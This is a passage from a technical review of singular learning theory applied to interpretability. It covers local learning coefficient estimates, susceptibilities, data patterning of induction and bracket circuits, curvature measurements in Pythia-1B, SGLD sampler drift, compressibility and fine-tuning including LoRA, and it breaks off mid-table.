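The observable $\phi$ also connects susceptibilities to the LLC, because its average multiplied by $n\beta$ is the estimate of the head's weight-refined LLC. A susceptibility therefore indicates roughly how that LLC would change if the data contained slightly more of the token.

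Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities in the same small language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They used principal component analysis to find groups of heads whose susceptibilities vary together. The first component is nearly uniform across the heads and mostly reflects whether a token begins or ends a word. It accounts for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

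The second component accounts for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separates the induction circuit (two induction heads, two previous-token heads and the current-token head) from the other 11 heads, which are multigram heads. It separated the circuit in all four training runs. The third component picks out five heads, including the three that match brackets, but its meaning is less clear.

The team already knew which heads belonged to the induction circuit, so these results show that susceptibilities can recover a known circuit, but not yet that they can find an unknown one. The susceptibilities also correlated very little with the change in a token's loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues conclude that the two methods provide different information, but this also means that researchers can't infer from a large susceptibility which predictions would fail without the head.

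In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M. They calculated the response of every attention head to 780,000 tokens and grouped tokens that produced similar responses, which gave 510 clusters. Tokens with different uses were often in different clusters. For example, the opening bracket in a function call such as "f(x)" was in a different cluster from the one in a list label such as "(a)". Different words with the same use, such as "will", "must" and "should", shared a cluster.

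About half the clusters (259) matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into simpler patterns. The clusters also remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues tested them with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, rerunning the clustering on larger models produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, possibly because sampling becomes harder as models grow.

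These clusters make it more plausible that susceptibilities reflect how a model uses a token, since the token alone doesn't determine its cluster. They don't identify the heads responsible, and the experiment used finished models. A new cluster during fine-tuning might indicate a new mechanism, but researchers would still have to find the mechanism and test it.

### Changing a circuit by changing its data

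*Patterning* turns the method around. If susceptibilities show how a model's structure responds to data, researchers should be able to choose a change in structure and calculate the change in data that would produce it. Let $d\mu$ be the desired change in the heads' observables, $dh$ the change in the weight of each training example, and $\chi$ the matrix of susceptibilities. For small changes $d\mu=\chi\,dh$, and the smallest change in the data that comes closest to the target is

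$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse for matrices that don't have one.

*Patterning* tests this on the induction circuit. According to the formula, changing the weight of the tokens associated with a principal component should strengthen or weaken that component's pattern of heads. *Patterning* used the second component, which separates the induction circuit from the other heads. It multiplied the loss on the most strongly associated tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models with each multiplier. It then used attention patterns to check whether induction heads had formed.

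Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a multiplier of 0, but formed earlier and attended more strongly to the right tokens with a multiplier of 2 or 4. Models with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

The selected tokens are largely the ones that induction heads help to predict, which makes the result less surprising. Removing repeated sequences found with a simple text search would probably also have prevented the heads from forming. The experiment didn't include a comparison with text search or with randomly selected tokens, so it shows that the component identifies data that drive the circuit, but not that susceptibilities were needed to find those data.

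A second experiment avoids this problem because the right data weren't obvious. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the two kinds of bracket. Testing it on the missing strings afterwards showed which method it had learned, because only a model that counts would accept them.

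Susceptibilities were used to find examples that should affect one method's LLC more than the other's. They were calculated for the whole network, so they did not identify a particular head. One group of examples consisted of correctly nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding more of these was expected to raise the LLC of models that check nesting, making that method less likely. Adding more strings from a second group, which had nearly equal counts, was expected to raise the LLC of models that count, making counting less likely.

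| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings, 100 new models |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the intended direction, and both methods classify all the added strings correctly. With the almost nested strings, the LLC also changed as predicted, rising substantially for models that check nesting and barely moving for models that count. With the almost equal strings, the LLC was supposed to rise for models that count, but it fell for all models, most of all for those that check nesting. That intervention therefore succeeded for a different reason than intended. *Patterning* suggests that the changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes small ones. The almost nested strings, for instance, replaced more than a third of the incorrect examples.

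These experiments are stronger evidence than an LLC curve that changes direction when a circuit forms, because the susceptibilities determined which data to change and predicted the direction of the effect before the new models were trained. Opposite changes to the data also had opposite effects, which a coincidence in timing can't explain. However, the experiments tested whether susceptibilities can identify data that shape a mechanism, not whether a curve can show when a mechanism changes.

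The compute required is another obstacle. Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the original model. According to *Patterning*, this ratio should fall as models grow, because the compute needed to train a model optimally grows with the square of its size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components at one checkpoint grows only in proportion to its size. Researchers have measured related quantities in larger networks, including individual components of Pythia-1B and a reward model with nine billion parameters.

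## Does it follow mechanisms in a billion-parameter language model?

In Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, the shape of the loss around a component's weights changes along with the component's importance to the model's predictions. But most of this agreement comes from a trend that nearly all the components share, so the shape is a poor guide to which of them has changed. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, identified a circuit using only interventions and then compared it with the shape of the loss at all 154 of the model's checkpoints. They also found that standard SGLD, the sampler behind most LLC estimates, moves this model's weights far enough to change its predictions substantially.

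### A circuit found without geometry

The task is to close brackets in the right order. After "( [ ]", for example, only the round bracket can be closed. The test strings contain four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. Pythia-1B learned the task only partly. Where a closing bracket comes next, its top prediction is correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also valid at that point. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

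The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each one, then restored components to an ablated model one at a time until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They used attention patterns, path patching and other tests to work out what each component did. The resulting circuit has 26 components. The early ones encode the brackets and track which are still open, later heads read the type that must close next, and the last MLPs adjust the final prediction.

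They also checked what the components pass on. They identified the directions in the residual stream that encode the open brackets and removed only those directions from the outputs of eight early components. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The account is incomplete, because the model kept about 76% of its preference for the correct bracket when the circuit components could write only the identified directions.

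Removing a component can improve the model's predictions or worsen them. The last three MLPs, for instance, push its predictions away from the correct answer. The team therefore measured each ablation's effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones, whether they got better or worse.

### Measuring curvature near the checkpoint

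Ji and colleagues measured the geometry by moving one component's weights in random directions while freezing the rest, as for a weight-refined LLC. They also used the KL divergence as the loss, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum and prevents negative estimates.

They measured distances relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. They allowed a move to change the predictions by a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats, and accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the weights moved by 2.5% of their typical size, practically every draw stayed within these limits. At 20%, all the draws stayed within them for only about half of the component–checkpoint pairs.

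This close to the checkpoint, the loss rises almost exactly like a parabola in every direction. The curvatures $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ of these parabolas are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which for this loss is the same as the Hessian. The Fisher trace is their sum. For a loss made only of parabolas, the LLC estimator gives

$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\,\mu_i}{1+s\,\mu_i}, \qquad s=\tau r^2,$$

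where $\tau$ takes the place of $n\beta$ and $r$ is the typical distance that the penalty allows. (In the earlier notation, $\gamma = 1/r^2$.) Suppose a component has only two directions, and compare the estimate at a low and a high value of $s$.

| Curvatures | Fisher trace | Estimate at $s=0.01$ | Estimate at $s=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.00496 | 0.541 |
| 2 and 0.001 | 2.001 | 0.00981 | 0.543 |
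| 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.00545 | 0.950 |

At the low value, the estimate is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace, so doubling the larger curvature almost doubles the estimate. At the high value, the larger curvature already contributes almost its maximum of 1/2, so doubling it hardly changes the estimate, which rises only when the second direction is also constrained. The estimate at this value is a soft count of constrained directions, each adding about 1/2 once its curvature is well above $1/s$. The exact LLC is 1 in all three rows because both directions curve upwards.

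In a real component, the count doesn't level off as $s$ increases. Ji and colleagues calculated it from approximate spectra, without sampling, for all 144 components at every checkpoint. The count grew about fourfold as $s$ rose from 100,000 to a million, and even faster beyond that as it included more weakly curved directions. They used the count at a million, but that cutoff was a choice, and the result isn't the component's LLC.

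### A trend shared across the model

At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates generally had larger ablation effects. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.64 overall, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the attention heads. The team made these estimates at $s=10$, where their rank correlation with the Fisher trace (the sum of the curvatures) is 0.997, so the trace would have given nearly the same result.

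Whether the two measurements change at the same time matters more for dating a reorganization. The team correlated changes in each component's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in its ablation effect, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, with a median of 0.51. The median was slightly higher for the circuit components (0.56) than for the others (0.49). New strings gave nearly the same results.

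However, the Fisher traces correlated almost as well with the typical ablation effect across the model as with each component's own. Replacing each component's ablation curve with the median curve of all the components still gave a correlation of 0.50. Using the curve of a randomly chosen component gave 0.26. Most components' Fisher traces matched their own ablation curve better than they usually matched the others' curves, so some of the signal is specific to each component, but the model-wide trend accounts for much of the agreement. The Fisher traces also follow very similar curves, with a median correlation of 0.91 between components. They fall by a median factor of 9.4 and rise again late in training.

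Even this long fall depends on the unit of distance. At every checkpoint, Ji and colleagues used the typical size of the weights at the final checkpoint as the unit, so a given distance always meant the same change in the weights. In these units, the Fisher trace of the first head in the first layer fell from 0.167 to 0.054 over training. When they used the size of the weights at each checkpoint instead, the trace rose from 0.010 to 0.054. Both choices are reasonable, but they could lead a researcher to find different turning points.

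Changes elsewhere in the network can also alter a component's Fisher trace. To measure this, the team built hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints, and divided each change in the trace among three parts of the network. Later parts, which determine how the model uses the component's output, accounted for 44% of the change. Earlier parts, which supply its input, accounted for 35%, and the component's own weights for only 21%. During the late rise, changes in the component's own weights alone would typically have lowered the trace. A turning point in one head's curve is therefore weak evidence that the head itself has changed.

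One curvature measure, specific to each component, uses only the direction that makes the component's whole output slightly stronger or weaker, instead of adding up all the directions. Changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. But slightly weakening an output is a small ablation, so this mainly shows that small and complete ablations agree. After adjusting for this measure, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relationship with the ablation effect (0.07).

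### Growth that the count misses

The count of constrained directions is more specific to each component than the Fisher trace. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own ablation effect, but only 0.13 with changes in the median effect across the model. The correlation with the component's own effect was much weaker inside the circuit, at 0.09 for its 26 components compared with 0.47 for the other 118. This gap also appeared among heads alone and among MLPs alone.

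Ji and colleagues' explanation is that once a circuit component has formed, it becomes more important by responding more strongly along directions that are already constrained. This is the change from the first row of the table to the second, where the Fisher trace doubles and the count stays almost the same. That stability could be an advantage for a detector that has to ignore reweighting.

The explanation is plausible, but these correlations don't prove it. The team also adjusted them for the Fisher trace, so the 0.09 means that the count adds little information beyond the trace for circuit components. It doesn't directly show that the count stays constant while they grow stronger. To test that, researchers would need to track individual directions from one checkpoint to the next.

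### Two reorganizations during pretraining

The eight attention heads in the first layer offer a better test of whether geometry can detect a reorganization. At step 32,000, the heads were largely redundant. Ablating all eight reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33. The model had come to depend on the heads individually, yet its overall preference for the correct bracket was almost unchanged (3.55 at step 32,000 and 3.54 at the end).

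The local LLC estimate for the group more than doubled over the same period, from 1.80 to 3.90. This rise alone isn't enough to count as a detection, because the published Fisher traces show a similar rise almost everywhere. The eight heads' traces rose by a factor of 2.2 in total, and those of seven randomly chosen components outside the circuit rose by factors of about 2.2 to 2.8. A researcher who didn't already know about the first-layer heads would have had no reason to pick them out.

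The traces also can't reveal the redundancy. Changes in the sum of the eight traces matched changes in the sum of the separate ablation effects (0.71), but not changes in the joint effect (0.03). Measuring the heads together gives some information about how they interact. At the final checkpoint, the joint LLC estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates, as the theory predicts when the heads can partly compensate for one another.

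The second reorganization is more like a shift from one head to another. On strings with two types of bracket, one head in the eighth layer contributed most at step 1,000, and another was the most important of a group of three at step 3,000. By the end, only the third head still helped, and removing either of the others slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct bracket. Ji and colleagues plot these ablation effects alongside the heads' SGLD estimates, but they don't test whether the estimates change direction when one head replaces another.

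### A weaker match on natural text

The match between geometry and ablation was much weaker on brackets in natural text. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and among attention heads it was slightly negative. The model was correct on 83.6% of the natural closing brackets, compared with 60.1% in the matching set of synthetic strings, so failure at the task doesn't explain the weaker match.

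The natural test used only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 synthetic ones, and the team hadn't identified the circuit on natural text. The units also matter. When the team moved every weight by the same typical amount, whatever the size of its matrix, the correlations were 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. This version also changed the size of the displacements, so it doesn't show which units are better, but it does show that neither 0.64 nor 0.16 describes a fixed relationship between geometry and mechanism.

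The study covers one model and one synthetic task, and only during pretraining. It is still the most direct test so far of whether component geometry follows a known mechanism in a model of this size.

### Does the LLC add anything to curvature?

Near the checkpoint, sampling gave almost the same estimate as the formula, which needs only the full set of curvatures. The first possible correction to the average loss comes from terms that grow with the fourth power of the distance, such as $u^4$. At $s=10{,}000$, this correction was 0.03% of the estimate for the median component and below 0.33% for nine out of ten components.

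This seems to conflict with the regression transformer result described earlier, where the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian missed three of the four stage boundaries that the LLC estimate showed. Both results can be right, because the trace and largest eigenvalues leave out most of the spectrum, including the many weakly curved directions that determine the count. The sampler in that experiment may also have moved far enough for other features of the loss to matter.

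The small correction also doesn't prove that the exact LLC is half the number of curved directions. The count was still growing at the largest values of $s$, and a direction with no curvature, as in the example with loss $u^4$, could contribute to the LLC without being visible at these settings.

The fourth-power term was also a poor guide to a component's role. After adjusting for the Fisher trace, its correlation with the ablation effect was −0.24. It correlated more strongly with the ordinary SGLD estimates (0.50), which suggests that those estimates partly reflect the loss far from the checkpoint.

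Pairs of components gave slightly better evidence for looking beyond curvature. Ji and colleagues measured how much changing one component alters the model's response to changing another, and compared this with the part of a joint ablation's effect that the separate ablations don't explain. For 43 pairs in the circuit, the median correlation over training was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, versus about 0.05 for matched pairs. The difference was consistent but small. The calculation also requires choosing the pairs in advance, and 144 components form more than 10,000 pairs.

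### How far the standard sampler moves

The draws for the ordinary SGLD estimates did not stay near the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues tested five components and the full model at four checkpoints, using settings from the reference software for LLC estimation. Even with the smaller of two step sizes, the weights typically ended about three times their usual size away from where they started. None of the 48 chains ended within the limits on how much the predictions could change.

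Most of this movement was accumulated noise. At each of 160 steps, the sampler added noise with a variance of 0.00001 to every weight, for a typical displacement of $\sqrt{160\times0.00001}=0.04$. The gradient was much weaker than the noise, but it still fine-tuned the model on the small set of test strings. The average loss fell below the checkpoint's, and the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases.

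The team had used different settings, with a much smaller $n\beta$, to estimate every component at every checkpoint. In the same test, these settings moved the weights by almost five times their typical size. When the sampler moved all the model's weights at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 nats of a model that gives all 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability.

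A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem. To keep the weights within about 5% of their typical size, $\gamma$ would have to be around 700,000, compared with 100 in the reference settings. At that strength the penalty outweighs the loss so heavily that the sampler draws almost the same weights whatever the model has learned. The team concluded that researchers have to set explicit limits on the draws, because tuning the chain can't keep the draws near the checkpoint while still measuring the loss.

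These tests show that a stable chain isn't enough, so researchers also need to report how far the weights moved and how much the model's predictions changed. Because the tests used plain SGLD, they don't show how far the weights would move under the version that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend, which adapts the step size for each weight.

### Compressibility of larger models

Lau and colleagues' estimates are accurate on deep linear networks but may still be wrong for large transformers. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for an independent check that would work on language models. If a model's weights can vary a lot without making its predictions much worse, it should be possible to store them less precisely.

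Their theory connects the LLC to the length of a message that describes the model and then uses it to encode data. For rounding, the argument is less formal. Suppose a model has $d$ weights and its loss may rise by at most $\varepsilon$. Comparing the volume of one cell in the rounding grid with the volume of weights within the tolerance gives the number of bits needed for each weight:

$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

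A higher LLC should therefore mean that the model needs finer rounding.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the loss increase within 0.5 nats. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). Other limits on the loss increase gave similar curves.

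Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When the team replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLC estimates were generally harder to compress, although the largest model levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight also had the expected effect, but adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave more complicated results. The results from removing attention heads were too irregular for the comparison.

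The straight lines are less convincing than their $R^2$ suggests, because the LLC estimate and the number of rounding levels both mostly rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues point out that the number of levels follows a similar curve when plotted against the training step. A stronger test would compare models at the same step, with similar losses but different LLC estimates. The linear fits also use the number of levels, whereas the formula predicts a straight line for its logarithm, the number of bits, although the two can look alike over a narrow range.

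The size of the estimates is a bigger problem for the theory, because they were only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. If a model with 6.9 billion weights had an LLC of 500, the formula would give less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5 nats. Rounding each weight to one of just two values takes a full bit per weight. The formula leaves out constants and applies only to very small tolerances, so this mismatch doesn't refute it, but the agreement supports only the direction of the relationship.

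Urdshals and colleagues say that the estimates depend on the temperature, that the theory behind SGLD doesn't fully cover neural networks, and that the true values probably differ from the estimates. They compare checkpoints of the same model under the same settings and assume that the error doesn't distort the comparison. They also say that their framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning.

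Their settings suggest that these sampled weights were also far from the checkpoint. With $n\beta=30$, an estimate of 300 would mean that the average loss of the sampled weights was 10 nats above the checkpoint's. Even an estimate of 100 would mean a rise of 3.3 nats, more than six times the tolerance they used for rounding.

They didn't compare the LLC with curvature, which should also predict compressibility. If the loss is quadratic, rounding the weights to values $\Delta$ apart raises it by about $\Delta^2/24$ times the sum of the curvatures. Computing the Fisher trace at each checkpoint would show whether the LLC estimate predicts the effect of rounding better than curvature does.

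### Can estimates far from the checkpoint still be useful?

An estimate from distant weights can be useful even if it isn't the LLC in Watanabe's theory. It measures how much the model's loss rises when a lot of noise is added to its weights, which may be related to how the model works. The wider region could even help when measuring compressibility, because coarse rounding also moves the weights a long way.

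In Pythia-1B, the ordinary SGLD estimates tracked a change in the model's activations more closely than any of the local measurements did. Ji and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket from the activations. The probe became much more accurate over the course of the model's training, and the SGLD estimates of individual components tended to rise with its accuracy. The median correlation was 0.46 after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but doesn't establish that the model uses it.

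The estimates could also help researchers decide which components to test. At the final checkpoint, all eight first-layer heads were among the 23 components with the highest SGLD estimates, and ablating them together halved the model's preference for the correct bracket. The SGLD ranking was also much more stable between synthetic strings and natural text, with a median correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.35 for the ablation ranking. A more stable ranking isn't necessarily better, since the model may use different components for the two kinds of text.

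For the full model, the SGLD curve was close to an inverted loss curve, as the LLC curve seems to have been in some stages of the small transformers. The SGLD curve's correlation with the negative loss was 0.99 across all checkpoints. The match was weaker after step 2,000, so the curve contained some information beyond the loss.

The evidence on timing is the least encouraging. The correlation between the SGLD estimates and the probe fell from 0.46 to 0.02 when Ji and colleagues compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints. The estimates followed the feature's slow development over training but gave almost no indication of when it was changing.

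## What does the coefficient mean when training starts from a pretrained model?

In fine-tuning, the local learning coefficient depends on whether researchers compute the loss on the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data. The coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, and the pretrained weights are usually not at a minimum on the fine-tuning data, so an estimate at the start of the run doesn't measure the quantity in the definition. Existing theory helps explain which checkpoints adapt well and how the coefficient behaves in some common kinds of fine-tuning, but it doesn't predict when a mechanism will change.

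### The same weights on two kinds of data

Suppose a model predicts a number as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the right answer is always $x_1$. In the pretraining data, $x_2$ is always zero. In the fine-tuning data, both inputs vary independently. If each varying input has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared errors are

$$L_{\text{pre}}=(w_1-1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{fine}}=(w_1-1)^2+w_2^2.$$

Suppose pretraining ends at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. These weights minimize the loss on both datasets, so fine-tuning can't reduce it further. On the pretraining data, $w_2$ can take any value without changing the loss, and the LLC is 1/2. On the fine-tuning data, changing either weight raises the loss, and the LLC is 1. Switching datasets therefore doubles the LLC even though the weights stay the same.

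Switching from pretraining data to fine-tuning data after the last pretraining checkpoint would produce this jump at the first step of every run. Using only one dataset removes the jump, but either dataset can miss part of what the model learns or has learned. If the fine-tuning target were $x_1+5x_2$, training would move $w_2$ from 0 to 5, but the LLC on the pretraining data would stay at 1/2 throughout. The LLC on the fine-tuning data would reflect the model's dependence on $w_2$, but those data might not exercise other skills the model learned in pretraining. It therefore makes sense to plot one curve for each dataset.

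Mixing the datasets still leaves a choice, because the LLC estimate depends on the share of fine-tuning data. The exact LLC of the mixture is 1 for any nonzero share, since $w_2$ then affects the loss. But with $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=1$ and a chain that has run long enough, $w_2$ adds 0.19 to the estimate if 1% of the data come from fine-tuning and 0.43 if 10% do.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* says that estimating the coefficient on data other than the training data still makes sense if the weights are near a local minimum of the loss on both datasets. The two-input model meets this condition at the start, but most fine-tuning runs don't, because they begin near a minimum of the pretraining loss and end near a minimum of the fine-tuning loss. Neither dataset therefore suits the whole run.

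### A starting point that is not a minimum

The two-input model also shows how the estimate goes wrong away from a minimum. Suppose the fine-tuning target is $x_1+x_2$, so that training moves $w_2$ from 0 to 1. The table gives the standard estimate on the fine-tuning data, again with $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=1$ and long chains.

| $w_2$ | Fine-tuning loss | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −29.0 |
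| 0.5 | 0.25 | −6.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

The exact LLC at the final weights is 1, so the last estimate is about right. From every checkpoint, the sampler moves to the region around $w_2=1$, so the average loss of the sampled weights hardly changes. The LLC curve is therefore the fine-tuning loss curve turned upside down, as it seems to have been in parts of pretraining, and its climb from −29 doesn't measure degeneracy.

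Other estimators avoid negative values without solving the problem. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) reviews several, including the heat-capacity estimator, which multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by $(n\beta)^2$. This estimator can't be negative because a variance can't be, and it doesn't use the checkpoint's loss. In the example, it gives 0.98 at the start of fine-tuning and 0.97 at the end. The first value looks reasonable, but it describes the solution that fine-tuning has yet to reach, because the sampler has already moved there from the checkpoint.

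A better option is to replace the labels with the checkpoint's own outputs, as in the Pythia-1B measurements. Every checkpoint is then a minimum of the loss on either dataset. In the example, the LLC stays at 1/2 on the pretraining inputs and at 1 on the fine-tuning inputs for the whole run. A detector of reorganization should show no change here, since fine-tuning only changes the value of one weight.

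### Small datasets and repeated passes

Fine-tuning datasets are often small, and training goes through them several times. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) used four datasets with between 1,000 and 13,679 examples and made four passes through each in batches of 64, which is about 63 steps for the smallest dataset. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes runs of ten passes, with checkpoints saved after half a pass, one pass and so on up to the tenth.

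The free energy formula depends on the number of independent samples, and training on the same example again doesn't increase that number. In the earlier comparison of two solutions, the posterior switched at about 2,300 samples, so with 1,000 examples it favours the simpler solution however many passes the training makes. Counting four passes as 4,000 samples would wrongly predict a switch. Independent samples are also harder to count in text, because the tokens in a document aren't independent of each other.

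The posterior therefore stays the same during such a run, and how far the weights move depends on the optimiser's settings. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, a reported transition appeared after the fourth pass at one learning rate but did not appear within ten passes at a lower one. To look for a Bayesian transition in fine-tuning, researchers would have to compare runs on datasets of different sizes, each trained until it settles, rather than checkpoints within one run.

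### Which checkpoints are easy to fine-tune?

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, apply the free energy formula to pretrained models directly. They want to predict which of several pretrained checkpoints will do best after fine-tuning. Their idea is that a checkpoint $w^*$ is easy to adapt if many of the weight settings around it have a low loss on the new task. They measure this with the downstream free energy,

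$$F^1 = -\log\int_{B(w^*)} e^{-mK^1(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $B(w^*)$ is a ball around the checkpoint, $m$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $\varphi$ is the prior, and $K^1(w)$ is the fine-tuning loss in excess of the lowest possible loss. When $m$ is large,

$$F^1 \approx mK^1(w^{*1})+\lambda^1\log m.$$

Here $w^{*1}$ is the best parameter setting for the new task anywhere in the ball, and $\lambda^1$ is the LLC there. Because the formula uses the LLC at $w^{*1}$ rather than at the checkpoint, the checkpoint doesn't need to be at a minimum. For the same reason, we can learn little from $\lambda^1$ about how the model works before fine-tuning begins.

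Developers often don't know the new task in advance, so Munn and Wei bound the downstream free energy by a quantity that needs only pretraining data. If $K^0$ and $\lambda^0$ are the excess loss and the LLC on the pretraining data, the bound is

$$K^1(w^{*1})+\lambda^1\frac{\log m}{m} \;\le\; MK^0(w^*)+D+\lambda^0\frac{\log m}{m}.$$

$M$ is the largest factor by which any example is more common in fine-tuning than in pretraining. $D$ measures how far the right answers differ between pretraining and fine-tuning, and doesn't depend on the weights. A checkpoint with low loss and a low LLC on the pretraining data should therefore have low free energy on the new task.

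The bound holds only if $M$ is finite and $\lambda^1$ is no larger than $\lambda^0$. The two-input model breaks both conditions. Pretraining never includes a nonzero $x_2$, so $M$ is infinite, and the LLC rises from 1/2 to 1. Munn and Wei give the example of pretraining on horses and fine-tuning on cars, and recommend the method for cases where the pretraining data are much more varied than the fine-tuning data. Even then the bound can be too loose to use, because $M$ is at least a million if a type of text makes up one millionth of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data.

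The proof also has a gap when fine-tuning changes the right answers as well as the questions. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right in pretraining, "no" is always right in fine-tuning, and the lowest probability the model can give to "yes" is 0.6. The excess loss in fine-tuning is $\log(1/0.4)=0.92$. The LLC terms are equal and cancel, so with $M=2$, $K^0=0.02$ and $D=0.69$, the bound is only 0.73. The proof does work if only the questions change, but training a model to refuse requests that it used to answer changes the right answers too.

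The experiments don't depend on the proof. Munn and Wei trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on 64 classes from the CIFAR-FS dataset. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time, with five random seeds for each of 17 settings, for 85 checkpoints in total. They then gave each network a new output layer and fine-tuned it on classes it hadn't seen, with a much lower learning rate for the old layers. One test used all 20 new classes and 9,600 training images. The other made 100 passes over 25 images, five from each of five classes.

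Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum in pretraining all lowered the estimated free energy and raised accuracy after fine-tuning. The table shows how strongly this accuracy correlates with the free energy and with two other measures that researchers have linked to transfer. Geometric complexity measures how complicated the learned function is, and neural collapse measures how tightly the network clusters images of the same class.

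| Measure on the pretrained model | All 20 classes | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Free energy has a small lead in the first test and a large one in the second. This fits the theory, because the LLC's weight in the bound, $\log m/m$, is about 135 times larger for 25 images than for 9,600. A second network, VGG-16, gave similar results on mini-ImageNet.

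These correlations aren't evidence about the LLC alone, because the free energy estimate is the total pretraining loss plus the LLC times $\log n$. With 38,400 pretraining images, a difference of 0.001 in the average loss changes the estimate as much as a difference of 3.6 in the LLC. Munn and Wei found that the pretraining losses often ended up close together, but they would have to be extremely close for the LLC to account for all the differences in free energy. The optimiser settings could also have changed both the free energy and adaptability without one affecting the other.

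The method predicts how well a checkpoint will adapt. It uses a single measurement from before fine-tuning starts, so it can't show when changes happen during fine-tuning.

### Low-rank adaptation

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces an $m \times d$ weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, where $B$ is $m \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d$, and $r$ is called the rank. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 weights instead of 589,824.

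Doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves their product unchanged, as does multiplying $A$ by any invertible $r\times r$ matrix and $B$ by its inverse. With one row, one column and a rank of 1, the product is $uv$, as in the earlier examples. LoRA's weights can therefore move in some directions without changing the product, so half the number of weights overstates the LLC.

Ferry and colleagues show that the frozen network matters as well. They consider one adapted layer in a network with a single output, and replace the network by its linear approximation around the pretrained weights. Let $h(x)$ be the signals that enter the layer on input $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the output's sensitivity to each signal that leaves it. The update changes the output by approximately

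$$\sum_{i,j} g_i(x)\,(BA)_{ij}\,h_j(x).$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $BA$ carries incoming signal $j$ to outgoing signal $i$. It matters only for inputs where signal $j$ is active and the output depends on signal $i$. If no input in the data meets both conditions, the entry can take any value without changing the loss. Ferry and colleagues collect the products $g_ih_j$ into a matrix, the forward-backward covariance, which shows which updates change the loss on the data.

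The smallest example has two incoming signals, two outgoing signals and a rank of 1, so LoRA trains two reading weights $a_1,a_2$ and two writing weights $b_1,b_2$. The correct update carries incoming signal 1 to outgoing signal 1 with strength 1 and does nothing else.

| Entries the data can't detect | Loss, up to constant factors | LLC |
|---|---|---|
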